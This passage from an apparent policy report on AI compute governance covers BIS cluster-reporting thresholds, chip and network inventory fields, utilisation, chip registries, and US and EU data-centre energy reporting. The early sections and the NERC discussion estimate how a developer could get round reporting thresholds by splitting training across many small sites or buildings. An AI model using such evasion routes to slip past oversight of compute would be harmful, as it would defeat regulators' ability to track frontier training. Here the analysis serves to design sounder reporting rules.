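The factor η (eta) is the share of the sites' work that a single cluster would also have needed to do. It falls as the sites go longer between exchanges, compress their messages more and, above all, have more copies to average. The factor χ (chi) is a penalty for models that are too small for the amount of training they receive. A small site has little memory, so it can only hold a small model.

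| Operations after the η discount | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations after both discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The two-site run slightly overshoots its target. Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold for training runs without owning a single site large enough to require registration. The results for the smaller runs are fairly convincing. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the figure in the first row.

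The last row is much less certain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to models and networks many times larger. Even if the estimate is right, 4,706 hidden sites with about 75,000 H100s would achieve only as much as a single cluster using a fifth of the operations. That fifth is roughly what Epoch AI, a research group, estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. In one building, at 40% of their 8-bit peak, the same chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in 19 days. These numbers don't fully support Rahman's statement that hidden sites could match current frontier models, though a developer using better methods than OpenAI had in 2023 would get a better model from the same amount of computing.

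A developer could stay under BIS's threshold far more easily than under the limit in Rahman's study. At 16 bits, BIS's 10²⁰ OP/s is about 6,300 times that limit, so the developer would need two or three large halls rather than thousands of small sites. In Rahman's study, splitting a run between two sites wastes about 20% of its computing, over a connection 3,000 times slower than 300 Gbit/s. The 2024 threshold would have listed large clusters whose owners were willing to obey the law, but it would have done little to find a developer determined to hide.

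Rahman also recommends a memory test, because older chips such as Nvidia's A100 have a lot of memory for their speed and let a small site hold a larger model. Sites would have to register if they exceeded either the computing power or the memory of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes between them. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ run by about half. He describes the burden on others as minimal and gives 640 gigabytes as the memory of a typical eight-chip server. That was true of the H100 generation, but Nvidia lists 1,440 gigabytes for its eight-chip B200 server, which exceeds the threshold. Every company that bought even one would have to register it, which might suit a treaty to restrict AI but would be excessive for a survey of industrial capacity.

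### How many owners would have to report

BIS's 2024 estimate of zero to 15 companies covered both large models and large clusters, so it is unclear how many cluster owners BIS expected. If all 15 companies filed and split the 5,000 reporting hours a year equally, each would spend about $33,000 a year at an assumed $100 an hour, roughly the price of one B200 chip.

The number of large clusters has certainly grown since then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. BIS published its proposal in September 2024, 27 months ago. If the pace has held since Epoch's data ended in mid-2026, quarterly sales of AI computing power would have doubled three times, to about eight times their level when BIS made its estimate.

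Estimating how many sites this would cover takes some guesswork. In 2024 it took about 101,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ OP/s at 16 bits, and it seems reasonable to assume that one to five American sites were at or near that size. If clusters of all sizes have since grown in line with chip sales, and halving the threshold always doubles the number of sites above it, then 8 to 40 sites would qualify today. Counting at 8 bits would raise the range to 16 to 80 sites, and counting at 4 bits would raise it to 32 to 160. The 2024 site count is the weakest part of this estimate, but BIS could reasonably plan for a few dozen sites. The number of companies would be smaller, perhaps not far above 15, because the biggest cloud and AI companies each own several sites.

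On these assumptions, the choice between 16-bit and 4-bit precision has the same effect as 18 months of industry growth, so it deserves at least as much attention as the 10²⁰ threshold.

BIS expected to keep the number of filers down by updating its thresholds. If it had raised the cluster threshold eightfold to match chip sales, an owner would now need about 355,000 B200s to reach it, and the example cluster would fall below the threshold. That might be acceptable in a study of industrial capacity, where the largest sites account for much of the total, but it makes less sense for security. Rahman uses an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year, which implies that a cluster can now do work that would have required one about 12 times as large in September 2024. A government worried about what a cluster can produce has reason to keep or even lower the threshold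 and accept more reports. It could limit the work by giving smaller sites a shorter form.

### The objection to compute thresholds

Some critics think computing power is the wrong thing to measure. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, Omaar argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that thresholds based on computing power could miss high-performing models and hold back innovation by burdening open-source projects.

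A reporting threshold based on cluster size can miss capable models, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. A training run of 10²⁵ operations today may well produce a better model than a run of 10²⁶ did a few years ago. But cluster reports record hardware. If BIS wants to know how much computing capacity American industry has and who owns it, capacity is the right thing to measure, and leaving out a good model trained on a small cluster doesn't make the answer incomplete.

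A threshold in chips or TPP can also be applied earlier than one based on what models can do. Models can't be tested until they exist, but a company knows how many chips it has ordered months before it switches them on.

The cluster test would place little burden on open-source projects. Few own anything close to 44,400 B200s, and those that do belong to large companies with legal staff. It is less clear whether a project that rents a cluster would have to report, because BIS did not say whether renting counts as "coming into possession". A final rule should require the owner to report, since the owner already has the hardware records.

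Omaar's objection is stronger if the government hopes to use cluster reports to find out who is training powerful models. A developer with 22,000 B200s, about half the 16-bit threshold, could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The proposal's separate test for training runs would catch that developer if the run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but not if better methods achieved the same result with half as many. Lowering the cluster threshold to close this gap would require reports from many companies that train no models. Asking developers about their models would be simpler.

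## Recording chips and interconnects

The topics BIS listed in 2024 did not include hardware, so owners above the reporting thresholds would still need to know what hardware details to record. A useful inventory has about a dozen fields, and owners can fill in most of them from their existing purchasing and maintenance records. It is harder to define each field so that two owners with identical equipment would give the same answer.

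### The fields for chips

The simplest form has one row for each batch, meaning chips of the same model that the owner installed at one site in the same month. The maker and exact model come first, since officials can look up most of a chip's properties from them. Published figures don't always agree, so owners should report the memory in the version they installed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the B200 with 192 gigabytes of memory, while NVIDIA's eight-chip server has 180 gigabytes per chip. Over 50,000 chips, the difference is 600,000 gigabytes, enough to hold 600 copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter.

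Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, limits how quickly it can write text. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chip has to read all the parameters it is using. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes. A B200 reads about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens a second for a single user. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula and gets about 14 for the older A100. The B200 then performs only about one operation per byte it reads, although it is fast enough to perform about 280. Operators get around this by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. A government that wants to estimate how many people a site can serve therefore needs the memory figures as well as OP/s.

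The form should count running, stored, failed and retired chips separately. Chips in storage may mean that the owner is short of power. Retired chips may still be useful to a buyer, so the form should record where they went. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that about 5% of heavily used A100s fail each year, extrapolating from the manufacturer's specification and data on older chips. At that rate, the example cluster would lose 2,500 chips a year.

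"Date installed" could mean the day a chip arrived, the day a technician put it in a rack, or the day it started work. The AI company Reflection tests every new or repaired server for two to two and a half hours before using it, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The day a server first passes such a test would be a clear definition.

The form should also list the owner, the operator and the main tenants, which can be three different companies. Elon Musk's xAI built the Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis, but its rival Anthropic now uses it to run finished models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. A register that listed only owners would attribute the cluster's more than 220,000 chips to the wrong AI developer. Naming every tenant that used more than, say, 10% of the chip-hours in a quarter would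 fix this without requiring cloud companies to disclose their whole customer lists.

### Why a single total can mislead

Policy proposals often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats a data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents as large. The example cluster has about 114,000, based on 16-bit speed. The conversion for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, depends heavily on which figures are compared. The table uses dense rates, and Nvidia describes its Rubin figures as preliminary.

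| Basis of comparison | H100s equal to one B200 | H100s equal to one Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit speed | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| Memory | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 | 6.6 |

So 10,000 Rubin chips could count as either 40,000 or 88,000 H100s. Total processing performance (TPP) has a similar problem with the B300, an upgraded B200. Both chips have the same dense speed at 16 and 8 bits, but the B300 is 50% faster at 4 bits. Because TPP uses the highest result, using B300s in the example cluster would raise its TPP from 1.8 billion to 2.7 billion, even though it would train no faster at 16 or 8 bits.

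A combined total of old and new chips also doesn't show whether they work well together. In a training run that gives every chip an equal share of the work, the fast chips finish early and wait for the slow ones. Tom's Hardware attributes Colossus 1's poor suitability for training to its mix of chip generations, though it also mentions reports that xAI had more capacity than its users needed.

Custom chips and their interconnects are harder to record. Google, for example, designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and connects each one directly to its neighbours in a grid. Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis found that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Most other designers rented out access to their chips instead of selling them. An inventory based on sales records would miss those chips, so the owners have to report them.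 More companies may soon design their own chips, as The Information's recent report *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* suggests. For any chip without a public data sheet, the owner should supply the dense speed in each number format, the memory, and the memory and link bandwidths. Officials can then calculate any total they need from the separate rows.

### Links within a server or rack

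NVIDIA calls the three layers of interconnect scale-up, scale-out and scale-across. Scale-up links join chips inside one server or rack. Officials should ask how much bandwidth each chip has over these links and how many chips share them.

In the example cluster, groups of eight chips share these links. Nvidia's GB200 system extends them to all 72 chips in a rack, according to the *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD GB200 Reference Architecture*. A 1.4-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would fill the memory of eight B200s, leaving no room for users' conversations. A rack of 72 has nine times as much memory. Two sites with equal chip counts may therefore differ in how well they serve the largest models, because a model too large for one group has to send intermediate results over slower links.

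### The network across a hall

Scale-out links connect the servers in a hall. Large training runs depend on these links, so O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that knowing which chips a developer has connected helps to check its claims about training. The form should record bandwidth per chip, topology (the pattern of connections), oversubscription, and the number of chips that can exchange data at full speed.

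Oversubscription means that the upper layers of a network have less capacity than the servers below could use. On a 4:1 network, a chip with a 400 Gbit/s connection gets only 100 Gbit/s when all the chips send data to distant servers at once. If a developer splits a trillion-parameter model across 64 chips and trains many copies, each chip has to send about 500 gigabits per training cycle to average the copies' changes at two bytes per parameter. This takes 1.25 seconds at 400 Gbit/s and five seconds at 100 Gbit/s. In a ten-second cycle, the developer could probably hide the shorter delay by sending data while the chips calculate, but hiding the longer one would be much harder.

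Officials can work out the oversubscription ratio themselves from cable counts. NVIDIA's (2025) reference design for 16,384 B200s has 16,384 cables between the servers and the first layer of switches, and the same number between each pair of layers above. If the cables are equally fast, equal counts mean that the network is not oversubscribed. In the same proportions, the example cluster would need about 3,900 switches and 150,000 cables. If its owner reported 50,000 cables between the servers and the first layer of switches but only 12,500 between the next two layers, the network would be oversubscribed 4:1. The question has to specify the network that chips use to exchange results, because NVIDIA's design also has a separate storage network with a ratio of about 4:3.

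Topology affects which kinds of traffic run well. In a "rail-optimised" network, chips in the same position in different servers share a switch. AMD's *1024-8192 GPU Reference Cluster Design* recommends a three-layer version for campus-sized clusters. It favours exchanges in which chips pass data around a ring, as they often do when averaging results, but loses little performance when any chip may need to reach any other. AMD limits an alternative, a three-layer tree, to about 32,000 chips in the recommended configuration. The report for a 50,000-chip site built from two such trees would have to give the size of each tree as the number of chips reachable at full speed. Other three-layer trees are larger; Glenn K. Lockwood describes Colossus as having more than 100,000 H100s on one that uses 400 Gbit/s Ethernet.

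Serving users requires much less of this network, at least when each copy of a model fits in one server. In that case, a site with 50,000 B200s and a heavily oversubscribed network could serve nearly as many people as the example cluster, but would be much worse for a single large training run.

### Links between buildings

For scale-across links, the most useful figures are the total capacity between each pair of buildings and the distance between them. This capacity can be far lower than the capacity inside a hall. A hall with 25,000 chips has 10 million Gbit/s of connections to its own servers. A bundle of one hundred 400 Gbit/s fibres between two such halls carries 40,000 Gbit/s, or 0.4% of that. If each hall trains its own copy of a trillion-parameter model, the bundle can carry the 16,000 gigabits of changes from each cycle in 0.4 seconds.

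The bandwidth needed to train a model across several sites is also falling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites DeepMind research that achieved comparable model performance with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. Owners should therefore report links between their sites even when these look too slow for training, and should say whether they have used the links to train models. When serving models, the buildings can work independently, and each mainly needs a good connection to its users.

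### How much useful work the chips do

Chips fall short of their peak OP/s because they wait for memory, for the network and for each other, and because they slow down to stay within power and temperature limits. Engineers measure the result as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model requires:

MFU = (6 × parameters used per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak OP/s per chip)

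The six is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change.

Measured utilization is lower than many planners assume. Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 chips and reached 21% when the run was going smoothly, or 18% on average. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) reported an average of 25.1% across 608 training jobs on H100s. In a separate two-week review, they found a fleet average of about 20%, compared with the 35–50% they consider healthy. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% and a peak of 31% on up to 512 chips. The Information reported about 11% at xAI, which had around 500,000 Nvidia chips, but its source was a person who had seen an internal memo. For large training jobs, 18–25% is a reasonable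 starting point, and 40% is optimistic. At 20%, the example cluster would take 52 days to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations, twice as long as at 40%.

Interruptions reduce output further. Only 77% of the Beam run's 21.9 days went into training steps that Reflection kept, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. The run recovered from failures 103 times, and a typical restart took about an hour, including the time to get back up to speed. After Reflection fixed several problems, the productive share rose to 92.3% for the final fifth of the steps.

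Running at its 16-bit peak rate for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the example cluster would perform 8.7 × 10²⁶ operations, though its useful output would be much smaller.

| Assumption | Share of peak | Useful operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40% MFU with no interruptions | 40% | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 25.1% MFU, productive 92.3% of the time | 23% | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 18% MFU, productive 77% of the time | 14% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

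At the measured values in the two lower rows, the cluster could complete one or two runs of 10²⁶ operations a quarter, compared with eight at its theoretical peak. A single run on all 50,000 chips might not achieve even this. At the Beam run's failure rate per chip, such a run would stop about every 35 minutes, often before it had returned to full speed after the previous stop. The owner would need more reliable equipment, software that can continue without the failed machines, or several smaller runs.

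The inventory should record utilisation in a separate field from capacity, because utilisation can change without any new hardware. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics team that had left a debugging setting on, and turning it off raised utilisation 2.5 times. The owner should also state which peak it used to calculate utilisation. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that utilisation can exceed 100% if a developer trains with 4-bit numbers but divides by the 16-bit peak. Mistakes in the numerator are harder to spot. The reported utilisation for one job at Nvidia was 54%, but counters built into the chips measured 26%. The training software had overstated the operations the model needed by a factor of about three.

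### A count or a registry

A cluster's owner can report how many chips it has or list each one by serial number. In October 2024, Chaudhry asked BIS on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to add a chip registry to its proposed rule (*BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, 2024). Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs, describe a full registry that would record each chip's serial number, ownership history, location, declared use and transfers.

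A registry would be cheap for the government to set up. CNAS estimated that a pilot for exported chips would cost less than $1 million and a full programme about $11 million a year, mostly for staff to inspect a sample of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both a chip registry and a simpler register of data centres as feasible within a year.

Owners would do more of the work. If the example cluster's owner replaced 2,500 failed chips a year and spent ten minutes recording each replacement, the updates would take about 420 hours a year. In 2024, BIS estimated that each of 15 companies would spend 333 hours on a year's filings. Automation could reduce the work considerably. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate compute governance, suggests identifiers that software can read remotely.

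A registry that tracks individual chips would let the government see that two companies had reported the same chips, or that a chip registered in Ohio had turned up abroad. An aggregate count would miss both, and it would not change if an owner sold 1,000 chips and bought 1,000 others between reports. The added detail also makes a registry more sensitive, because a leak could expose who buys from whom, and when. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also raises privacy concerns and suggests tracking only certain chips or large volumes.

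For a study of industrial capacity, counts by batch are enough. The owner can keep the serial numbers and produce them if an inspector asks. BIS can already require this under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. A registry makes more sense for exported chips, where the government's main worry is that particular chips will reach the wrong user.

### A specimen entry

Every detail of this entry, including the companies, is invented. The chip's specifications are those of the real B200.

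| Field | Entry for 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Owner and operator | Cloud company A |
| Main tenant | AI developer B, 70% of chip-hours; no other above 10% |
| Maker and model | Nvidia B200, eight-chip server version |
| Installed | 20,000 chips in September 2026; 30,000 in October 2026 |
| Count | 50,000 chips in 6,250 servers |
| Status | 49,200 running; 560 in storage; 240 failed; none retired |
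| Memory per chip | 180 gigabytes, read at 8,000 gigabytes per second |
| Dense peak per chip | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ OP/s at 16 bits; 4.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8; 9 × 10¹⁵ at 4 |
| Site total | 1.1 × 10²⁰ OP/s at 16 bits; 1.8 billion TPP |
| Links within a server | 8 chips; 7,200 Gbit/s per chip in each direction |
| Network across the hall | 400 Gbit/s per chip in each direction; three-layer fat tree; no oversubscription |
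| Chips reachable at full speed | All installed chips |
| Links to other buildings | 800 Gbit/s in total; not used for training |
| Utilisation in November | 22% of dense 16-bit peak; productive 85% of the time |
| Serial numbers | Owner holds the list |

### Common errors

The most damaging mistakes come from counting the wrong unit. An owner with 50,000 chips would report only 6,250 if they entered the number of servers instead. Counting GB200 "superchips" would halve the total, because each superchip is a module containing two B200s, and a rack of 72 chips has only 36 of them. Each B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, so counting those would double the total. Officials can catch most of these errors by asking for the number of both chips and servers and dividing one by the other.

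It is especially easy to record sparse performance as dense at a site with both B200s and Rubins, because NVIDIA's specification page for its eight-chip boards gives most B200 figures as sparse and most Rubin figures as dense. At 16 bits, the page lists 36 petaFLOPS (sparse) for eight B200s and 32 (dense) for eight Rubins, which makes the newer Rubins look slower. In dense performance, the Rubins are about 1.8 times as fast.

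Network figures can mislead in a similar way. NVIDIA gives the B200's link speed as 1.8 terabytes per second (14,400 Gbit/s), which adds both directions together, but its 400 Gbit/s figure for the hall network is for one direction. An owner who compared the two figures directly would overstate the ratio between the speeds by a factor of two.

Owners may also report ordered chips as installed, especially if they have already announced the larger number to investors. Counting an order for 20,000 more B200s would raise the example cluster's apparent size by 40% without adding any computing capacity that quarter. Orders belong with the expansion plans, along with the delivery date and the power supply the new chips will need.

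## Recording location, power supply and expansion plans

Officials could learn from a chip inventory what a cluster can compute, but not what could shut it down or how large it might be in three years. For that they need to know its location, its power supply and the owner's building plans. American energy agencies began collecting some of these facts in 2026, and the European Union has done so since 2024. Neither the American agencies nor the EU has announced a question that would yield a count of AI chips.

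### What counts as one site

The form needs to define whether the entry for an address covers a building, a campus or a group of linked sites. Suppose the owner of the example cluster had spread its 50,000 chips evenly over five buildings on the campus, and had another 10,000 chips at a site 30 kilometres away, connected by a fast fibre link. The largest entry would be 10,000 chips if each building were counted separately, 50,000 if each campus were, and 60,000 if linked sites were counted together.

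| Unit | Entries | Chips in the largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 6 | 10,000 |
| Campus | 2 | 50,000 |
| Linked sites | 1 | 60,000 |

No single building comes near the 44,400 B200s that would meet BIS's 2024 threshold at 16 bits, but the campus does.

Energy statisticians must also decide what counts as one facility. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026), the Energy Department's statistical agency, defined a data centre facility as a dedicated building, or a marked-off part of one, that mainly houses servers and their supporting equipment. A rented floor could therefore be a facility of its own. For EIA's planned national survey, the definition also includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The owner of a campus with five such buildings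 could reasonably file one return for the whole campus or a separate return for each building.

A cluster report can use one row per building, with a code for the campus and another for the group of linked sites, so that officials can add up the rows by building, campus or group. Each row needs map coordinates as well as a street address, because a campus under construction may have no address and a finished one may have several. It should also name the substation that feeds the building, because two campuses 20 kilometres apart may share a substation whose failure could stop both.

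Several companies can also be involved at the same address. Suppose a property company owns the land and buildings and holds the utility contract, cloud company A owns and runs the chips, and AI developer B rents most of them. If all three filed, simply adding up their reports would count the same chips three times and show 150,000. If only the property company filed, officials would get good power figures but probably no chip count. The chip owner should file and name the other two. All three matter to an analyst because the property company may be able to end the lease, whoever runs the building controls who gets in, and the AI developer decides what the chips it rents compute.

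In April 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes binding reliability standards for the grid, proposed one category of registrant for large computing sites. By August it had replaced this with separate registrations for the owner and the operator, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026).

### Contracted, installed and used megawatts

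"A 100-megawatt data centre" can mean several things. The example cluster's chips draw up to 50 megawatts (MW). Nvidia lists a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for an eight-chip B200 server, so the cluster's 6,250 servers can draw 89 MW, including the chips. Assuming the network and storage need another 6 MW, the computing equipment needs 95 MW at full load, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip.

Cooling and electrical losses add to the power the computing equipment draws. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At an assumed PUE of 1.25, the campus needs about 119 MW at full load. Owners normally report PUE as an annual average, but it is higher on hot afternoons, so a grid connection sized from the average would be too small.

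The form should have a separate line for each of these quantities. The figures are invented but consistent with the example cluster.

| Measure | Example | What it tells an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted power: the most the utility has agreed to deliver | 170 MW | How far the site can grow without a new agreement |
| Installed power: what the site's transformers and cooling can handle | 125 MW | How far it can grow without new electrical equipment |
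| IT capacity: the part of installed power available to computing equipment | 100 MW | How many chips would fit today |
| Highest power used in the past year | 112 MW | What the grid has to be ready to supply |
| Average power used | 90 MW | How heavily the owner runs the site |

Two owners with identical sites could truthfully report 170 MW and 90 MW. Contracted power is the figure most likely to overstate present computing, since it may include unbuilt halls, but it is the best guide to the near future. The example owner has 51 MW of contracted power beyond its current full load, enough for about 21,500 more B200s once it adds transformers and cooling. IT capacity is the better guide to the present, but it is also an upper limit, because a hall with 100 MW of IT capacity may be half empty. The average is useful mainly for cross-checking chip counts and utilisation.

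### Grid supply, on-site generation and backup

A site can take power from the grid, generate its own in normal operation, or keep generators that run only when the usual supply fails. Owners should report the megawatts of each separately, because a single total doesn't show how much the site depends on the grid.

Suppose the example campus has no regular generation of its own and 125 MW of diesel backup, enough to cover its full load. A day at full load takes 2,850 megawatt-hours. At an assumed 0.26 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, the generators would burn about 740,000 litres a day, so 1.5 million litres in the tanks would last two days. After that, the campus would need about 25 road tankers a day, probably at a time when hospitals wanted the same fuel. The form should therefore record hours of fuel as well as megawatts. It should also record what the backup covers. An owner that mainly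 trains models may protect only the storage and the network, because it can restart a training run from the last saved copy.

A site that regularly generates its own power, usually from gas, depends on a pipeline instead of the grid. On-site generation may also affect which sites keep running in a shortage. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, has proposed that from June 2027 it could cut power to large users without their own generation before taking its existing pre-emergency steps (Aton 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). If the example campus is in Ohio, it is in PJM's territory and could lose power under this rule during a heatwave, even if no equipment has failed.

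Cooling can also make a site dependent on local water. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100 MW American data centre directly consumes about as much water as 2,600 households. The report could include a line for the water source, which would take the owner a minute to fill in.

### What the Energy Information Administration asks

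National figures on data centre electricity use are still estimates. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the Berkeley Lab study that many American estimates rely on, took its input data from three commercial research firms. EIA wants to replace such modelling with data reported by the sites themselves.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began three pilot studies of data centres on 25 March 2026. It identified 196 companies running data centres in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia–Washington, DC area, and asked each for data on at least one site (EIA, 2026). The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, on-site generation, cooling, floor area, PUE and "server metrics", the topic closest to chips. Because participation was voluntary and different respondents received different subsets of the questions,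 the pilots could test a questionnaire but not produce an inventory.

On 27 November EIA proposed the national version, Form EIA-872, an annual survey of every US data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the survey, or about 8.7 hours each. EIA would run the survey in 2027, asking about 2026, and is taking comments until 26 January 2027.

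The 1 MW floor is very low for AI clusters. At 1.9 kilowatts per chip, it equals about 526 B200s, or 66 servers. If every site above the floor responded, the survey would cover every large AI site in the country, along with many bank and hospital data centres of no interest to BIS. It is unclear whether the form will ask about chips, because EIA described the content only as energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics and has not published the questions with the notice. EIA also did not say whether companies must answer, although it had told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that it planned a mandatory survey. It probably has the power to require one. Warren's office, in urging EIA to act, cited the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, under which EIA can demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

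BIS could not simply read individual Form EIA-872 returns. Voltgrid News reports that EIA would collect them under a 2018 confidentiality law and publish only aggregates. That law generally limits identifiable answers to statistical use. BIS could therefore get a reliable national total from the form but learn nothing from it about the campus in Ohio. The restriction on access would also weaken an owner's argument that BIS must not ask for power figures because another agency already has them.

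EIA uses Form EIA-860S to collect air permits and other data on backup generators from the agencies that issue the permits in every state, the District of Columbia and five territories, according to a comment letter from a group of State Attorneys General (2026). This spares data centre owners any work, but a permit only shows which generators an owner may run, not whether they have fuel.

A fourth EIA collection will come from utilities. On 1 December, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which is mostly about energy permits and overhauls federal permitting with new deadlines (Patel, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*, 2026). Trump signed it two days later (Council on Foreign Relations, *America Just Passed the Most Important Energy Law in a Generation*, 2026). Section 2114 is titled "Collection of data on computational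 load entities" (U.S. Senate, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2026). According to 商傳媒, it directs EIA to change Form EIA-861 to cover computing sites.

Utilities, power marketers and other electricity companies file EIA's Form 861 each year. They know how much power a customer buys, but they generally do not know which chips it runs, and a campus that generated all its own power might have no utility to report it. But reporting through utilities does not rely on the data centre's cooperation, so an owner who ignored a survey would still appear in its utility's return.

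### The grid operators' registers

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, is building a different kind of record through its proceedings on large electricity users. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy asked it to consider reforms that would connect these users faster. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued on 18 June, opened a case on PJM's rules under the commission's power to change unreasonable rates and terms. FERC sent parallel orders to other grid operators. The orders concern users of more than 50 MW that connect at more than 69 kilovolts, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026).

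PJM had planned to order power reductions itself, but members questioned whether it had the authority. Its June proposal included a Large Load Registry instead (PJM, 2026). The registry would record the location, service area and any own power supply of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. According to the American Public Power Association, states could use it to choose whose power to cut in a shortage. 商傳媒 reported in early December that FERC had approved the reporting requirement.

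The Joint EDCs (2026), a group of PJM's local distribution utilities, wanted more detail. They proposed recording each large user's power contracts and whether it could cut its demand within 15 minutes. The companies that sell the power would supply the information, and users could also volunteer it.

At a PUE of 1.25, a site reaches 50 MW with about 21,000 B200s, less than half the number needed to meet BIS's threshold at 16-bit precision. PJM's registry would therefore cover smaller AI clusters than BIS's threshold would have. But the registry records new demand, and the example cluster was already running by November 2026, so it would probably be missing until its owner expanded it. Even then, an expansion of just under 50 MW might not qualify.

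NERC's rules concern grid stability. According to the National Law Review, FERC found that computing sites had caused or worsened several grid disturbances, and gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to submit reliability standards and a rule requiring these sites to register. NERC had begun in April with a threshold of 20 MW at 60 kilovolts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). By October it had settled on 50 MW at 100 kilovolts (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). It sent proposals to FERC in November. For B200 sites, the change raised the registration threshold from about 8,400 chips to 21,000. If the owner of the five-building campus gave each building its own lower-voltage connection of 24 MW, the owner might not have to register.

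### How the European Union does it

The EU's database is based on the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a more detailed regulation of March 2024, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report every year. This threshold is half EIA's proposed floor and equivalent to about 263 B200s. Operators report the owner's and operator's names, the municipality, the type of site, installed IT power, total and IT energy use, energy from backup generators, water use and reused heat. The EU then publishes aggregated data.

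The EU also asks for server capacity, which EIA may or may not do. But it bases this on benchmark scores for general-purpose servers, which are a poor guide to the capacity of a rack of AI chips. It also exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. That exemption is sensible for an energy database, but it would be strange to leave those sites out of a security database.

| Collection | Who reports | Minimum size | Asks about AI chips? |
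|---|---|---|---|
| EIA pilots, 2026 | Data centre companies, voluntarily | None announced | Server metrics only |
| Form EIA-872, proposed | Data centres | 1 MW of IT capacity | Questions not yet published |
| Form EIA-860S | State air-permit agencies | Depends on permits | No |
| Form EIA-861, to be changed | Electricity companies | Not yet known | Unlikely |
| PJM's Large Load Registry | Utilities and power sellers | 50 MW of new demand | No |
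| NERC registration, proposed | Owners and operators | 50 MW at 100 kilovolts | No inventory announced |
| EU database | Data centres | 500 kilowatts of IT power | Server capacity, not chips |

EIA could fill the gap most easily by adding two questions to Form EIA-872, one on the number of AI chips and one on their main model. It would then have national totals by 2028 at little cost. BIS would still need its own report for information about a particular site.

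### How far ahead owners should report

The 2024 proposal would have required owners to tell BIS only about activities planned for the next six months. That is enough warning of chip deliveries, and it can cover a whole project if the owner works quickly and already has a building. For example, xAI says it built the first part of Colossus in a disused factory in 122 days.

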